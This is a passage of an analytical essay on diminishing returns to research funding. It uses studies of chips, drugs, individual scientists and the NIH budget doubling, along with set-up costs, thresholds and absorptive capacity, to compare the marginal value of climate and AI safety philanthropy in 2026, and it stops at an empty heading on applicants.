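In Bloom and colleagues' main calculations, doubling research effort in a given year doubles that year's progress, and research becomes less productive only as the technology advances. If this is right, the value of the next dollar depends on a field's stock of past research, not its current budget. A donor comparing climate and AI safety in 2026 should then use the ratio of accumulated foundation funding, which is about 11, instead of the ratio of 3 for annual giving.

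Researchers may also make each other less productive within a year, for example by working on the same idea. Bloom and colleagues test a version in which progress rises with research effort to the power of ¾, so doubling the effort raises that year's progress by 68%. They note that economists have not agreed on the right power, and that some consider values above 1 because researchers can help each other. They expect duplication to matter less when a field grows gradually. AI safety funding more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, so the size of annual budgets may matter more there than in most of the fields they studied.

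### New drugs per dollar

Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* describes an even steeper decline. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research fell about a hundredfold. It halved roughly every nine years, according to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*.

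The number of approvals stayed at about 20–30 a year until around 2010, so spending must have doubled about every nine years, and each doubling came with roughly 180–270 new drugs. That looks logarithmic, but drugs per dollar is an average for each year's spending, so it doesn't show how many approvals the industry would have lost if it had spent 10% less.

Scannell attributes much of the decline to the industry's past success. Once a drug's patent expires, its price often falls to about a tenth of the branded price, and any new drug for the same disease has to compete with the cheap generic. Generics filled about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now fill more than 90%. Companies have therefore moved to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where laboratory tests are poor at predicting which drugs will work in people. This is a form of diminishing returns, because the good that earlier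 research did leaves less for later research to do, and it can happen even if promising ideas are no harder to find.

Other causes have more to do with the passage of time than with spending. In Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell says US regulators have become steadily more cautious since 1962, when Congress tightened the rules after the thalidomide disaster. Companies have also given up methods that worked but would be unacceptable today, such as using patients as experimental material in the 1950s and 1960s. The drug industry would probably have faced many of the same restrictions even if it had spent far less over those decades.

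These factors could change η a lot. Suppose regulation and ethical standards alone would have made a new drug ten times as expensive in 2010 as in 1950. Past research would then account for only a tenfold decline. Since spending rose about a hundredfold, η would be 0.5, and a funding ratio of 25 would give the less-funded cause an advantage of 5.

Accounting for better tools instead raises the estimate of η. DNA sequencing, computer-aided design and automated screening became much cheaper or more powerful over the same period. If these improvements alone would have made each dollar ten times as productive, past research must explain a thousandfold decline, so η is 1.5 and the advantage is 125. Nobody knows the size of either effect, so the hundredfold fall is weak evidence for any particular η.

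Some of the money may have achieved little. Scannell thinks drug companies got into the habit of responding to problems by adding money and people, partly because bigger budgets signalled status. If he is right, a hundredfold rise in spending with steady approvals would partly reflect waste, and would be weaker evidence of how many good opportunities remained.

### The same scientist with more or less money

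Knowing what happens when the same people receive more money would be more useful to a donor. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* (Mairesse, Pezzoni and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to measuring this, using data on 240 scientists and engineers with public grants at a small, highly selective US university between 2000 and 2010. On average, each received $360,000 a year in these grants, with amounts ranging from about $10,000 to $2 million.

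Many scientists have several grants at once, so it is hard to tell which grant paid for which paper. Mairesse and colleagues credited a paper to a grant if the grant holder wrote it with a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher the grant had supported, and if the paper appeared in the year of the funding or the two years after.

Mairesse and colleagues compared each scientist's output in years with more funding and years with less. Better scientists tend to win more grants, so comparing different scientists would mix the effects of money and talent. They found that 1% more funding raised the number of papers by 0.33%, an elasticity of 0.33. The average impact factor, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's articles, fell by 0.11%. With twice the money, a scientist would publish about 26% more papers, in journals with an average impact factor about 7% lower.

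An elasticity of 0.33 means that the number of papers is proportional to F^0.33, where F is funding. The slope of that curve is proportional to F^(−0.67), so η is 0.67. A funding ratio of 25 then implies an advantage of 25^0.67, or about 9. Other estimates give different results:

| Measure of output | Comparison | Elasticity | η | Advantage at a ratio of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Same scientist over time | 0.33 | 0.67 | 9 |
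| Papers | Includes differences between scientists | 0.44 | 0.56 | 6 |
| Papers weighted by impact factor | Same scientist over time | 0.22 | 0.78 | 12 |
| Papers weighted by impact factor | Includes differences between scientists | 0.57 | 0.43 | 4 |

The weighted figures are the sum of the elasticities for the number of papers and their average impact factor. When the comparison includes differences between scientists, the average impact factor rises with funding, at an elasticity of 0.13. This is probably because the best scientists attract the most money, which makes the money look more productive than it is. Mairesse and colleagues also cite a study by Arora, David and Gambardella of Italian biotechnology researchers, which found an elasticity of 0.6, equivalent to an η of 0.4 and an advantage of just under 4.

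All these values of η are below the logarithmic value of 1. This evidence is more direct than the history of chips or drugs because it comes from comparing years with more and less funding over a short period. Mairesse and colleagues also tested whether a single elasticity fits the whole range of funding. When they compared each scientist only with themselves, they found almost no significant departures from the constant-elasticity curve, even among the best-funded scientists.

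Comparing the same scientist over time can also mislead, because errors in dating the money, such as when a scientist spends a grant later than planned, often make funding seem less important than it is. Mairesse and colleagues tried to correct for this at the level of individual grants. Adding up those results gave an elasticity of 0.29 for papers, close to the original 0.33.

Officials at the NIH had earlier reported that output levelled off at high funding. In one analysis, publications stopped increasing beyond about $300,000 a year. In another, productivity began to fall once grants passed $600,000–750,000. The second analysis credited all of a scientist's papers to NIH money, even if other agencies had paid for some of the work, which makes small NIH grants look more productive than they are. In 2017 the NIH proposed capping its support per scientist, but it dropped the idea after strong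 opposition.

### From laboratories to whole fields

The head of a laboratory has only so many hours for supervising students, and more grants bring more paperwork. Mairesse and colleagues cite a survey in which US researchers with federal grants spent 42% of their research time on administration. A field can avoid these limits by funding more people. Doubling the funding of each of the 240 scientists would produce about 26% more papers, but spending the extra money on another 240 equally good scientists would produce 100% more.

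The returns to a field therefore depend on how it grows. Suppose that, measured in doublings, half of its growth comes from new laboratories of the same quality and half from larger budgets for existing ones. The elasticity is then halfway between 1 and 0.33, or about 0.67. This gives an η of 0.33, so a funding ratio of 25 implies an advantage of only about 3. AI safety has grown in both ways. The first grant to Timaeus paid for a new research group, while the later grant to Resolution was more like a larger budget for an existing group.

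A field's returns could fall faster than a single laboratory's. The supply of good scientists eventually runs out. Extra money may also help one laboratory publish a result that a competitor would have published a few months later, which adds very little to the field. Each problem a laboratory solves also leaves fewer for the others. In the other direction, one laboratory's discovery or dataset can help hundreds of others, and a study of the first laboratory's own papers wouldn't measure this benefit.

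The choice of university also matters. Mairesse and colleagues suspect that the trade-off between more papers and better ones would be stronger among a less select group of scientists. Their data also cover only papers that appeared within about three years of the funding, while a field's easy problems can take decades to run out, as may have happened in drug research.

### Papers, citations and lives

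Donors rarely value papers for their own sake, and the good that papers do may grow faster or slower than their number. If results build on one another and the good grows with the square of the number of papers, the elasticity rises from 0.33 to 0.66, and the advantage at a ratio of 25 falls from 9 to about 3. If most papers add little and the good grows only with the square root of their number, the elasticity falls to about 0.17 and the advantage rises to about 15.

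Different measures of quality can move in opposite directions, so weighting papers by quality doesn't settle the matter. Mairesse and colleagues found that funding lowered the average impact factor of a scientist's papers. But they also cite a study of New Zealand's Marsden Fund, in which a grant was associated with a 3–5% rise in annual publications and a 5–8% rise in citation-weighted publications. *Estimating Idea Production* lists patents and economy-wide productivity among the most common measures of output. Patents are easy to count but vary hugely in value. Productivity is closer to what people care about, but it changes for many reasons unrelated to research.

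Estimates of diminishing returns can depend just as much on how research effort is measured. Bloom and colleagues compared the reduction in cancer deaths with the number of cancer publications and with the number of clinical trials. Between 1975 and 2006, the gain per publication fell by about 0.6% a year, or a sixth in total, while the gain per trial fell by 5.7% a year, or more than four-fifths in total.

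Scannell would ideally measure new drugs by the years of healthy life that patients gain, but considers this impossible to do with any precision. Doctors can take decades to learn how best to use a drug, and surgery and diagnosis improve at the same time. The number of approvals has roughly doubled since 2010, but this is a poor guide to the trend in health. Companies now develop more drugs for rare diseases, so each new drug has fewer eligible patients. A few successes can also outweigh all the others, as the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 did.

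The studies of chips, drugs and laboratories don't cover the kinds of grants that climate and AI safety donors make. Climate donors can count tonnes of avoided emissions, but AI safety donors would like to know how much a grant lowers the chance of a catastrophe. A count of papers is a poor substitute for that, and it misses much of what they fund, such as policy work and training. Even for public research, economists are still looking for better estimates. Clancy (2026) announced in April that a group of funders was offering money for work on the returns to public investment in research and development.

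Comparing the last grants that AI safety funders approved in different years would be more direct, but one year's growth is probably too small for this to work. The last grants of 2024 should have been about 2.3 times as cost-effective as those of 2025 if η is 1, about 1.8 times if it is 0.67, and about 1.4 times if it is 0.4. Few grantmakers could score projects consistently enough to tell these ratios apart.

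## Set-up costs, thresholds and increasing returns

The studies of chips, drugs and laboratories cover fields that already had trained staff, equipment and regular funders when the data begin. A new field has to spend money getting these before it achieves much, so its early money can do less good per dollar than its later money. In that situation, a small budget is a reason to expect less from the next dollar, whereas the argument from funding ratios assumes it is a reason to expect more.

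### The cost of starting from nothing

saulius ran into this problem with causes such as fish that anglers use as bait and rodents that people feed to pet snakes. Seemingly nobody was working on them, which at first looked like a point in their favour. But the first person to try would have no earlier research to build on, would probably have to start an organisation full of beginners, and would need to interest donors in a problem they had never heard of. Someone who wants to open another suicide hotline can hire experienced people, or simply fund an existing charity.

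Suppose a new charity must spend $400,000 before it can help anyone, and every $1,000 after that does one unit of good. Once it has spent $500,000, it has done 100 units of good, or one unit per $5,000 on average, but its next dollar will do five times as much good as its average dollar so far. An evaluator who looked only at that average would underestimate the value of further funding. If a donor had given the first $100,000 and no one had given more, the donation would have achieved nothing.

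saulius calls this a minor argument against new causes, because learning whether a cause is promising can be worth the set-up cost. It still affected a later judgement about wild animals. saulius, in *saulius's Quick takes*, describes wild animal welfare as too neglected for a huge impact right away. People who help farmed animals already know which intermediate goals to pursue, such as welfare reforms, while people who want to help wild animals still have to work out what their goals should be.

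Some set-up costs are lower because people have already developed the necessary skills in another field. A commenter on the original post expected the skills of existing animal charities to carry over to work on baitfish and pet snakes. saulius agreed about lobbying legislators but not about campaigns against companies, because those need a well-known company whose customers care about animals. AI safety has an advantage because its organisations can hire people who learned machine learning at universities and technology companies.

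Barriers can also disappear over time. In 2020, another commenter thought AI safety was still on the flat early part of its curve, because nobody was building anything like a dangerous AI and research papers only led to more research papers. Safety researchers can now test powerful systems that AI companies paid to build.

80,000 Hours expects increasing returns to be more common within organisations than across whole problem areas. That seems right for a field with many organisations, because a donor can give to one that is already running. Set-up costs therefore matter more for AI safety at $10 million a year than at $566 million. But a charity can stay too small for a long time, because donors don't reliably move their money to charities whose costs would fall with size. By contrast, a company whose costs fall as it grows can cut its prices, win customers from its rivals and keep growing.

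### Benefits that arrive all at once

A campaign for a new law can come close to winning and still achieve little. In a parliament of 101 members, a bill needs 51 votes to pass if everyone votes, so a campaign that persuades only 50 members leaves the law unchanged. It may have built support for another attempt, but most of its value depended on winning.

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that charity evaluators are bad at assessing work whose benefits don't grow smoothly with its budget. Evaluators divide a programme's past benefits by its past costs or, if they have enough data, the latest increase in benefits by the latest increase in costs. They then expect the next dollar to achieve about the same, until the charity has no room for more funding. Côté and Steuwer call this "myopic marginalism". It assumes that benefits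 vary continuously with scale, so a slightly larger budget never makes a huge difference. Handing out bednets fits this assumption, but Côté and Steuwer think much work on laws, institutions and social norms does not.

In their simplest example, a farmer needs to move a rock that takes two people to lift. The first worker alone moves nothing. If the farmer concluded that a second worker would also achieve nothing, the rock would stay where it was, so the farmer needs to compare groups of different sizes. One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which the group could form. It gives each worker half the credit for moving the rock.

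Social norms are harder because nobody knows how many people it takes to change them. Footbinding lasted a thousand years in China, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. Côté and Steuwer see the same pattern in female genital mutilation. In communities where men refuse to marry women who have not undergone it, a family that stops alone harms its daughter's marriage prospects, but every family would be better off if all stopped. A charity that persuades families one at a time may therefore appear to do harm until it reaches the tipping point. Past cases offer limited guidance on where that point is. Campaigners against footbinding, for example, had no earlier success to learn from because only China practised it.

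A known fixed cost causes much less trouble because an evaluator can include it in the calculation. A water treatment plant, for example, provides no clean water until someone has paid to build it, but after that each day's running costs buy the same amount of clean water.

For the harder cases, Côté and Steuwer want donors to stop treating a lack of measured results as evidence that a charity achieves little. They conclude that evaluators cannot fully rank charities with lumpy benefits against those with steady ones, and that donors may reasonably support either. A donor may prefer the safer choice but is not rationally required to. If all donors always chose the safer option, money would go to work on health and income, leaving work on justice and liberty underfunded.

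They still expect donors to be selective. Good signs in a charity include transparency, a record of meeting its own goals, a plausible route from those goals to the final aim, and a large benefit if the work succeeds. For harmful customs, laboratory experiments suggest that it helps to publish polls showing that people want change, spread information quickly, and compensate the first people to break with the custom.

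Most of this criticism concerns the use of past results, which the argument from funding ratios doesn't rely on. Lumpy benefits are a problem for that argument too, because it assumes a smooth curve, but a donor can estimate expected returns without knowing the tipping point. Suppose a village has 100 families, the number who must stop before the custom ends is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100, and ending it is worth 1,000 units of good. Leaving aside the harm to families who stop early, persuading the first family has a 1% chance of ending the custom, so its expected value is 10 units. If 50 families have stopped and the custom survives, persuading the next has a 1 in 50 chance and an expected value of 20 units, even though past spending has achieved nothing.

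A rough probability is usually enough to avoid valuing the 51st family at zero. Côté and Steuwer could answer that a donor has little basis for these probabilities, which is a fair objection to the exact figures. But they also accept that even unreliable estimates may reliably favour some programmes over others.

### A worked S-shaped curve

Increasing returns cannot last forever, since nobody can solve more than 100% of a problem. A field with set-up costs or a threshold may therefore follow an S-shaped curve, with marginal value rising at first and falling later. A simple example is

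value = x² ÷ (x² + c²)

where x is annual funding, value is the share of all possible good that the field achieves, and c is the funding at which it achieves half. Marginal value is then 2xc² ÷ (x² + c²)².

Let c be $1 billion for AI safety, and let climate funding stay at $15 billion, so climate's marginal value doesn't change. The table sets AI safety's advantage at 26 when its funding is $0.57 billion, to match the logarithmic figure for 2025. A climate curve with the same shape and the same total good, but with c at about $26 billion, would give this advantage.

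| AI safety funding ($bn) | Share of possible good achieved | Percentage points added by the next $1m | Advantage over climate, S-shaped | Advantage over climate, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 0.010 | 4 | 300 |
| 0.245 | 6% | 0.044 | 18 | 61 |
| 0.57 | 25% | 0.065 | 26 | 26 |
| 1.00 | 50% | 0.050 | 20 | 15 |
| 1.85 | 77% | 0.019 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.00 | 90% | 0.006 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 5.00 | 96% | 0.0015 | 0.6 | 3 |

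As funding grows from $50 million to $570 million, the value of the next dollar rises to 6.5 times its starting level, whereas under logarithmic returns it would fall by more than 90%. A donor who assumed logarithmic returns at $50 million would overestimate AI safety's advantage about 75-fold. Marginal value peaks at $577 million. At $1.85 billion it is 71% lower than at $570 million, and by about $4.2 billion the next dollar does as much good in climate as in AI safety.

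The rate of decline, η, also changes along the curve. It starts near −1, passes through 0 where marginal returns peak, reaches 1 at $1 billion, and approaches 3 at very high funding. Returns are therefore logarithmic only at $1 billion. The S-shape strengthens the case for climate when AI safety funding is either very small or large.

The curve is only an illustration, and its peak lies close to the 2025 budget because of the choice of c. If c were $10 billion, growth from $0.57 billion to $1.85 billion would triple the value of the next dollar. If c were $100 million, the same growth would cut that value by a factor of 32. The result also depends on whether c refers to annual or total spending. AI safety has received at least $3.5 billion over its history, so it passed a $1 billion threshold for total spending some time ago.

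#### Large gifts and pooled money

On an S-shaped curve, a large gift can do more good per dollar than a small one. If a field already has $0.05 billion, the average dollar of a $1 billion gift does 5.2 times as much good as the first dollar. If it already has $0.57 billion, the average dollar does 28% less good than the first. A commenter on saulius's post therefore suggests that donors measure neglectedness for an investment of the size they plan to make, rather than for one extra dollar.

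Donors also have more reason to coordinate. If ten donors with $100 million each fund ten different new fields that all follow this curve, each field achieves 1% of its possible good. If they all fund the same field, it achieves 50%, about five times as much good in total. But splitting $2 billion equally between two such fields does more good than giving it all to one, because $1 billion achieves 50% of the possible good in each, while $2 billion achieves only 80% in one.

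Small donors can get some of the same benefit by pledging money on condition that a project reaches its funding target. They can also hold a donor lottery. For example, 100 people could put in $1,000 each, and one of them, drawn at random, would decide where all $100,000 goes. Only the winner needs to spend weeks studying charities, so the group does this research only once.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

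In Cotton-Barratt's vaccine example, people could see the threshold in advance. When COVID-19 appeared, doubling vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million would have given no appreciable chance of solving the problem, because $2 million could never pay for distribution to billions of people. Doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have given an appreciable chance, although the two doublings are worth the same on a logarithmic curve.

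Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimates that developing a vaccine from scratch costs $460 million to $1.9 billion, with a mean of $960 million. It notes that distribution costs extra, and that a vaccine accomplishes nothing if nobody uses it. Suppose a funder treats every equal percentage step within the development range as equally likely to contain the true cost. Doubling the budget from $460 million to $920 million would then have a 49% chance of covering the development of a successful vaccine, while doubling it from $1 million to $2 million would have no chance.

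Early work can still be valuable if it attracts later funding, as Cotton-Barratt noted. If a $1 million study raises the chance of a $1 billion government programme by one percentage point, it brings in $10 million in expectation. The donor should subtract whatever good the government would otherwise have done with that money, but the study could still be an excellent use of $1 million. Cotton-Barratt thought this effect didn't matter for COVID-19, because governments and companies would obviously spend far more than $2 million anyway.

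The model of a problem of unknown difficulty supports a more general defence of the logarithmic assumption. Uncertainty about where a threshold lies smooths expected returns, so the assumption fails only for thresholds whose position people roughly know.

The reply mostly holds up in a numerical test. Suppose a cause achieves nothing until its funding reaches a threshold, and a donor's best guess is that the threshold is $1 billion. The donor's beliefs about the threshold form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two-thirds of the probability within some factor of $1 billion. The table shows how expected marginal value changes as that factor grows, when the donor doesn't yet know whether any of the spending has succeeded.

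| Factor | Range with two-thirds of the probability | Marginal value rises until funding reaches | η at $0.57bn | η at $1.85bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.5–2bn | $620 million | −0.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | $0.33–3bn | $300 million | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | $0.1–10bn | $5 million | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 20 | $0.05–20bn | $0.1 million | 0.9 | 1.1 |

A donor should expect nearly logarithmic returns at both of AI safety's recent budgets if they are uncertain about the threshold by a factor of ten or more, but not if they know it to within a factor of two or three. The distribution in the bottom row is about the narrowest that passes Cotton-Barratt's test, which allows no more than 30% of the probability in any tenfold range.

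The S-shaped curve with c at $1 billion fails that test badly. If it describes a donor's beliefs about where a single threshold lies, the donor puts 80% probability on a threshold between $333 million and $3 billion. The curve therefore suits someone who already knows roughly how much money AI safety needs, which few people could claim.

The reply depends on how we are uncertain about the threshold. In the village, each number of families was equally likely to be the tipping point, so every additional family had the same expected return before anyone learned how the earlier attempts had gone. The logarithmic spread makes sense for a research problem that might cost $10 million or $10 billion, but less so for a vote in a parliament of known size.

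### A satellite and an AI laboratory

Climate philanthropy has funded at least one project with a clear threshold. The Environmental Defense Fund, a US non-profit, launched MethaneSAT in March 2024 to map leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, starting with the oil and gas industry. Webb (2025), in *Satellite tracking oil and gas emissions goes dark*, puts the cost at $88 million and names Jeff Bezos and the government of New Zealand among the funders. Half that sum would not have bought half the measurements, because the satellite could not collect any data until it was built and launched.

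Once the satellite was in orbit, the $88 million already spent made further funding more valuable, because new money could go towards analysing its data or pressing companies to fix leaks. This strengthens the case for climate funding relative to AI safety, but only slightly, since $88 million is about 0.6% of a year's climate philanthropy. The same sum would have been 16% of AI safety's 2025 total, so the larger field can also pay for projects of this size more easily.

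Crossing the threshold did not guarantee the full benefit. The operators lost contact with MethaneSAT on 20 June 2025, about 15 months into what Gizmodo's *Lost in Space* describes as a five-year mission. The lead researcher, Steven Wofsy, told Harvard Gazette's *Methane tracking satellite lost in space* (2025) that the satellite had already collected enough data to map emissions. The Environmental Defense Fund promised in *MethaneSAT Loses Contact with Satellite* to keep processing the data and releasing results. Some of the increase in marginal value therefore outlasted the satellite. But a replacement would need another large sum upfront, and a small donation towards it would achieve little unless others paid the rest.

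In AI safety, the closest equivalent is the cost of training a large AI model. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory meant to act as a check on Google. It could not raise the billions of dollars it needed for training, so it set up a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited profit, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI*. Smaller donations could pay for research, but not for models on that scale.

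The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build a different kind of AI system that could spot risky actions by AI agents before they happen. Bengio told Axios that $30 million should pay for about 18 months of basic research (*AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety*, 2025). The article warns that LawZero may struggle to raise the larger sums it will need later, though Bengio expected investors and perhaps governments to help. Hemmadi's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (2026) reports a campaign to grow the team to more than 200 people and a letter of intent from the Canadian government to be a "meaningful backer". LawZero has said that it spends the vast majority of its money on computing power.

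This threshold held AI safety back when the field was small, because a few million dollars could not cover the training of a large model. In 2026 it favours AI safety. A field with $1.85 billion a year can contribute seriously to projects that were too expensive at $566 million, so marginal value should have fallen by less than the logarithmic drop in AI safety's advantage from 26 to 8. It is hard to say how much less, because "billions" is a loose estimate, and donors who are uncertain about the cost by a factor of ten should again expect nearly logarithmic returns.

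The shift also depends on the rest of the money arriving. A large donor can help secure it, for example by offering to match government funding. A small donor who doubts that LawZero will reach its target can give to a research group that needs only a few hundred thousand dollars, as Timaeus did when it started.

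## How fast a field can put new money to use

Even with all the money it wants, LawZero would need time to find and train a team of more than 200. Whole fields face the same limit. A field's absorptive capacity is how much new money it can use well within a given period, which depends on how quickly the number of researchers, organisations and grantmakers can grow. The returns curves discussed so far mostly leave this out, because they describe what a budget achieves once people have adjusted. After a sudden increase in funding, marginal value should fall further than the long-run curve implies, then partly recover.

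### A small model of a funding jump

Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, assume that the cost of expanding research rises more than in proportion to its speed. Building one new laboratory disrupts existing work, and building five at once probably causes more than five times the disruption. A simple rule of this kind, with an invented multiplier of 2, is

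cost of growing = 2 × (increase in yearly work)² ÷ last year's work

Growing by 10% in a year then costs 2% of what the field spent on useful work the year before, while doubling costs 200% of it. Suppose a field spends $500 million a year on useful work when its budget jumps to $2 billion and stays there. The field spends part of the budget on growing and the rest on useful work, which has logarithmic returns.

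| Year | Budget ($bn) | Useful work ($bn) | Cost of growing ($bn) | Value of the next dollar (before the jump = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.84 | 0.16 | 14 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 19 |
| Long run | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 25 |

In the first year after the jump, the next dollar does a tenth as much good as it did before, compared with a quarter as much on the long-run curve. An η of about 1.7 would produce the same fall. With climate giving at $15 billion and equal k, the next dollar to AI safety would go from doing 30 times as much good as the next dollar to climate to doing 3 times as much, and the ratio would then rise towards 7.5.

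The last column counts only the work done in the same year. A dollar in year 1 also leaves the field a little larger, which makes growth cheaper in year 2. Including these later gains raises the dollar's value from 10 to about 19, so most of the value that seems lost is only delayed. But this depends on the money continuing. If the budget fell back to $500 million in year 2, the field would have spent $1 billion on an expansion it could no longer afford to maintain.

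### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress raised the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds American medical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. This was a 66% increase after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. Growth then almost stopped. By 2007, according to Freeman and Van Reenen, the budget was worth 10.9% less than in 2004.

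#### What the money paid for

*Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) reports that the number of NIH awards rose by 47% and their average size by 23% after inflation. Applications rose by 43%, so the success rate stayed at about 30%. The NIH had no trouble finding applicants, but a steady success rate doesn't show that the additional projects were as good as the earlier ones.

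Medical schools also expanded, committing $15 billion to new research buildings between 1998 and 2007, compared with $3.2 billion between 1990 and 1997. They would need grants to fill those buildings long after the doubling had ended.

#### What happened to scientists

A doctorate in biomedical science usually takes more than five years, which is longer than the doubling took. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) found that biomedical scientists' wages rose relative to those in other careers while laboratories waited for new graduates. Foreign researchers filled most of the extra postdoctoral posts, temporary research jobs for people with doctorates. The number of principal investigators, the scientists who run laboratories, barely changed.

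When wages rise, part of a larger budget goes to paying more for the same work. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argues that this is a general problem, because salaries make up most research spending and the supply of researchers responds slowly to pay. Higher pay does help by attracting students. Blume-Kohout and Clack estimate that a 1% rise in biomedical wages went with about 3.4% more new graduate students. But students responded to the job market they saw when they enrolled, and many graduated just as NIH funding stalled.

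Competition for grants then became much harder. Between 2003 and 2006, applications from scientists who had previously held NIH grants rose by 21%, while awards to them fell by 18%. Their success rate dropped from 35% to 24%, and that of first-time applicants from 21% to 15%. By 2007, researchers were writing roughly two proposals for every award, according to *Be Careful What You Wish For*, Freeman and Van Reenen's shorter account of the episode in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Some of the extra scientific labour the doubling had paid for was now going into applications.

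#### What controlled studies found

The number of papers from US biomedical laboratories kept growing at a steady rate after 1999, although Sachs (2007), in *Is the NIH Budget Saturated?*, had expected a jump to match the doubling of the NIH budget. The lack of a jump is a warning sign, but papers appear years after the funding, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the doubling.

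Hur and colleagues tried to deal with the second problem by comparing biomedical postdocs with postdocs in other fields, before and after the money arrived. The doubling kept biomedical postdocs in their jobs about six months longer but did not significantly change the number of papers per person. Among them, US citizens stayed eight months longer and published no more, while foreign researchers with permanent residence published about 44% more without staying significantly longer.

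The finding of "no significant change" doesn't rule out a useful improvement, because the margin of error for the whole group runs from a 3% fall in papers per person to a 23% rise. The surveys also covered papers from the previous five years, so answers from 2001 include some years before the doubling. And a field's total output can grow even if output per person doesn't. The number of postdocs in the biological sciences grew by 18% during the doubling, so if each postdoc published at the same rate as before, postdocs would still produce about 18% more papers.

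*Does more money lead to more innovation?* (Lerchenmueller, 2018) compares scientists who won their first R01, the NIH's main grant for independent research, with similar scientists who had not won one. The study covers 14,547 people, with recipients drawn from 1995–1997 and 2001–2003. Winning the grant raised output in both periods, but by less in the second. Later recipients published 14% fewer papers over five years than the earlier pattern would predict, with 16% fewer citations and 9% less novelty, measured by new combinations of topics.

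Lerchenmueller thinks weaker competition made scientists more cautious. When about a third of proposals succeed, a strong scientist can win with a safe project and has less reason to try a risky one. The declines were 1.7 to 3 times as large among the top fifth of scientists as among the rest. A fall in standards alone, with the extra money going to weaker applicants, would not explain this difference.

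The results may also reflect the bust, because scientists who won grants in 2001–2003 did much of their next five years' work while the NIH budget was stagnating. The comparison group had mostly received other kinds of NIH grants, so the doubling may have helped them too and made the R01 look less valuable.

Even taken at face value, the decline is not especially steep. In Lerchenmueller's simplest comparison, for every 10 papers published by a matched scientist without the grant, a recipient published about 26 before the doubling and 23 after it, so the extra papers from the grant fell from 16 to 13. Grants had also become about 16% larger, so extra papers per dollar fell by around 30%. With a 66% larger budget, that corresponds to an η of about 0.7, close to the 0.67 that Mairesse and colleagues found for individual scientists under ordinary conditions.

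The controlled studies show diminishing returns during the doubling, but they don't clearly show that the speed of the increase made returns worse. The damage to careers after 2003 is better documented. In *Doubling Down*, Sampat (2023) calls the doubling's overall effects mixed at best and recommends gradual, sustained growth, along with experiments to learn which ways of awarding grants work. Sampat also notes that annual budgets put the NIH under pressure to spend money quickly. Private funders have an advantage here because they can commit money for several years or keep some in reserve.

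A fixed workforce may have little use for extra money. In one simulation, *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) removes the cap on total research funding, so the budget is limited only by how much researchers choose to raise. With no new researchers, the budget grows by only about 15%. The paper warns against taking this result too seriously, but it illustrates why a plan to triple a field's funding also needs a plan for finding more people.

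### AI safety in 2026: too little money, too few projects or too few judges?

During the doubling, the NIH budget grew by about 12% a year after inflation. AI safety giving is on course to more than triple in 2026 alone. If the field could not use the money well, it might lack either good projects or the people to find and judge them. If good projects still went unfunded, that would suggest money remains scarce.

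#### The grantmakers

Coefficient Giving says in its September 2026 post that staff time is the main limit on its impact. To get more from its existing staff, it now requires approval from only one person besides the main investigator for a typical grant. An initial $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in all of 2025.

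The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives rough staff numbers for each funder:

| Funder | Staff working on AI safety | Expected 2026 giving per staff member ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 3 | 83 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 1 | 40 |
| Lightcone Commons | 2, plus 15 part-time evaluators | 23 |
| Coefficient Giving | 75 | 13 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 18 | 11 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 10, plus 12 part-time recommenders | 6 |
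| Manifund | 2 | 4 |
| All 13 funders | 140 | 13 |

The 75 people counted for Coefficient Giving include a share of its operations and communications staff. Only 43 work on AI grant teams, which comes to about $23 million per person. The dollar figures in the last column do not count part-time evaluators. A high figure may also reflect large grants to familiar organisations, which take less work per dollar than hundreds of small ones.

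Delays are more direct evidence that grant evaluators are overstretched. Schmidt Sciences closed two calls for AI safety proposals in May and expected to decide by the end of summer, but had announced no winners by 1 November. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had more money than it expected and struggled to judge how to spend it. It recommended $63 million in its main round, after estimating $14–28 million, and its chief executive admitted that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators.

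Funders can sometimes send another $10 million to each organisation they already trust without hiring more grantmakers, and Coefficient Giving has been encouraging its strongest grantees to ask for more. But a funder can know that an organisation does good work without knowing what another $10 million would achieve there. Coefficient Giving also expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets. Its staff shortage is therefore partly a result of its high standards, and a funder with lower standards could give the money away faster.

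#### The applicants

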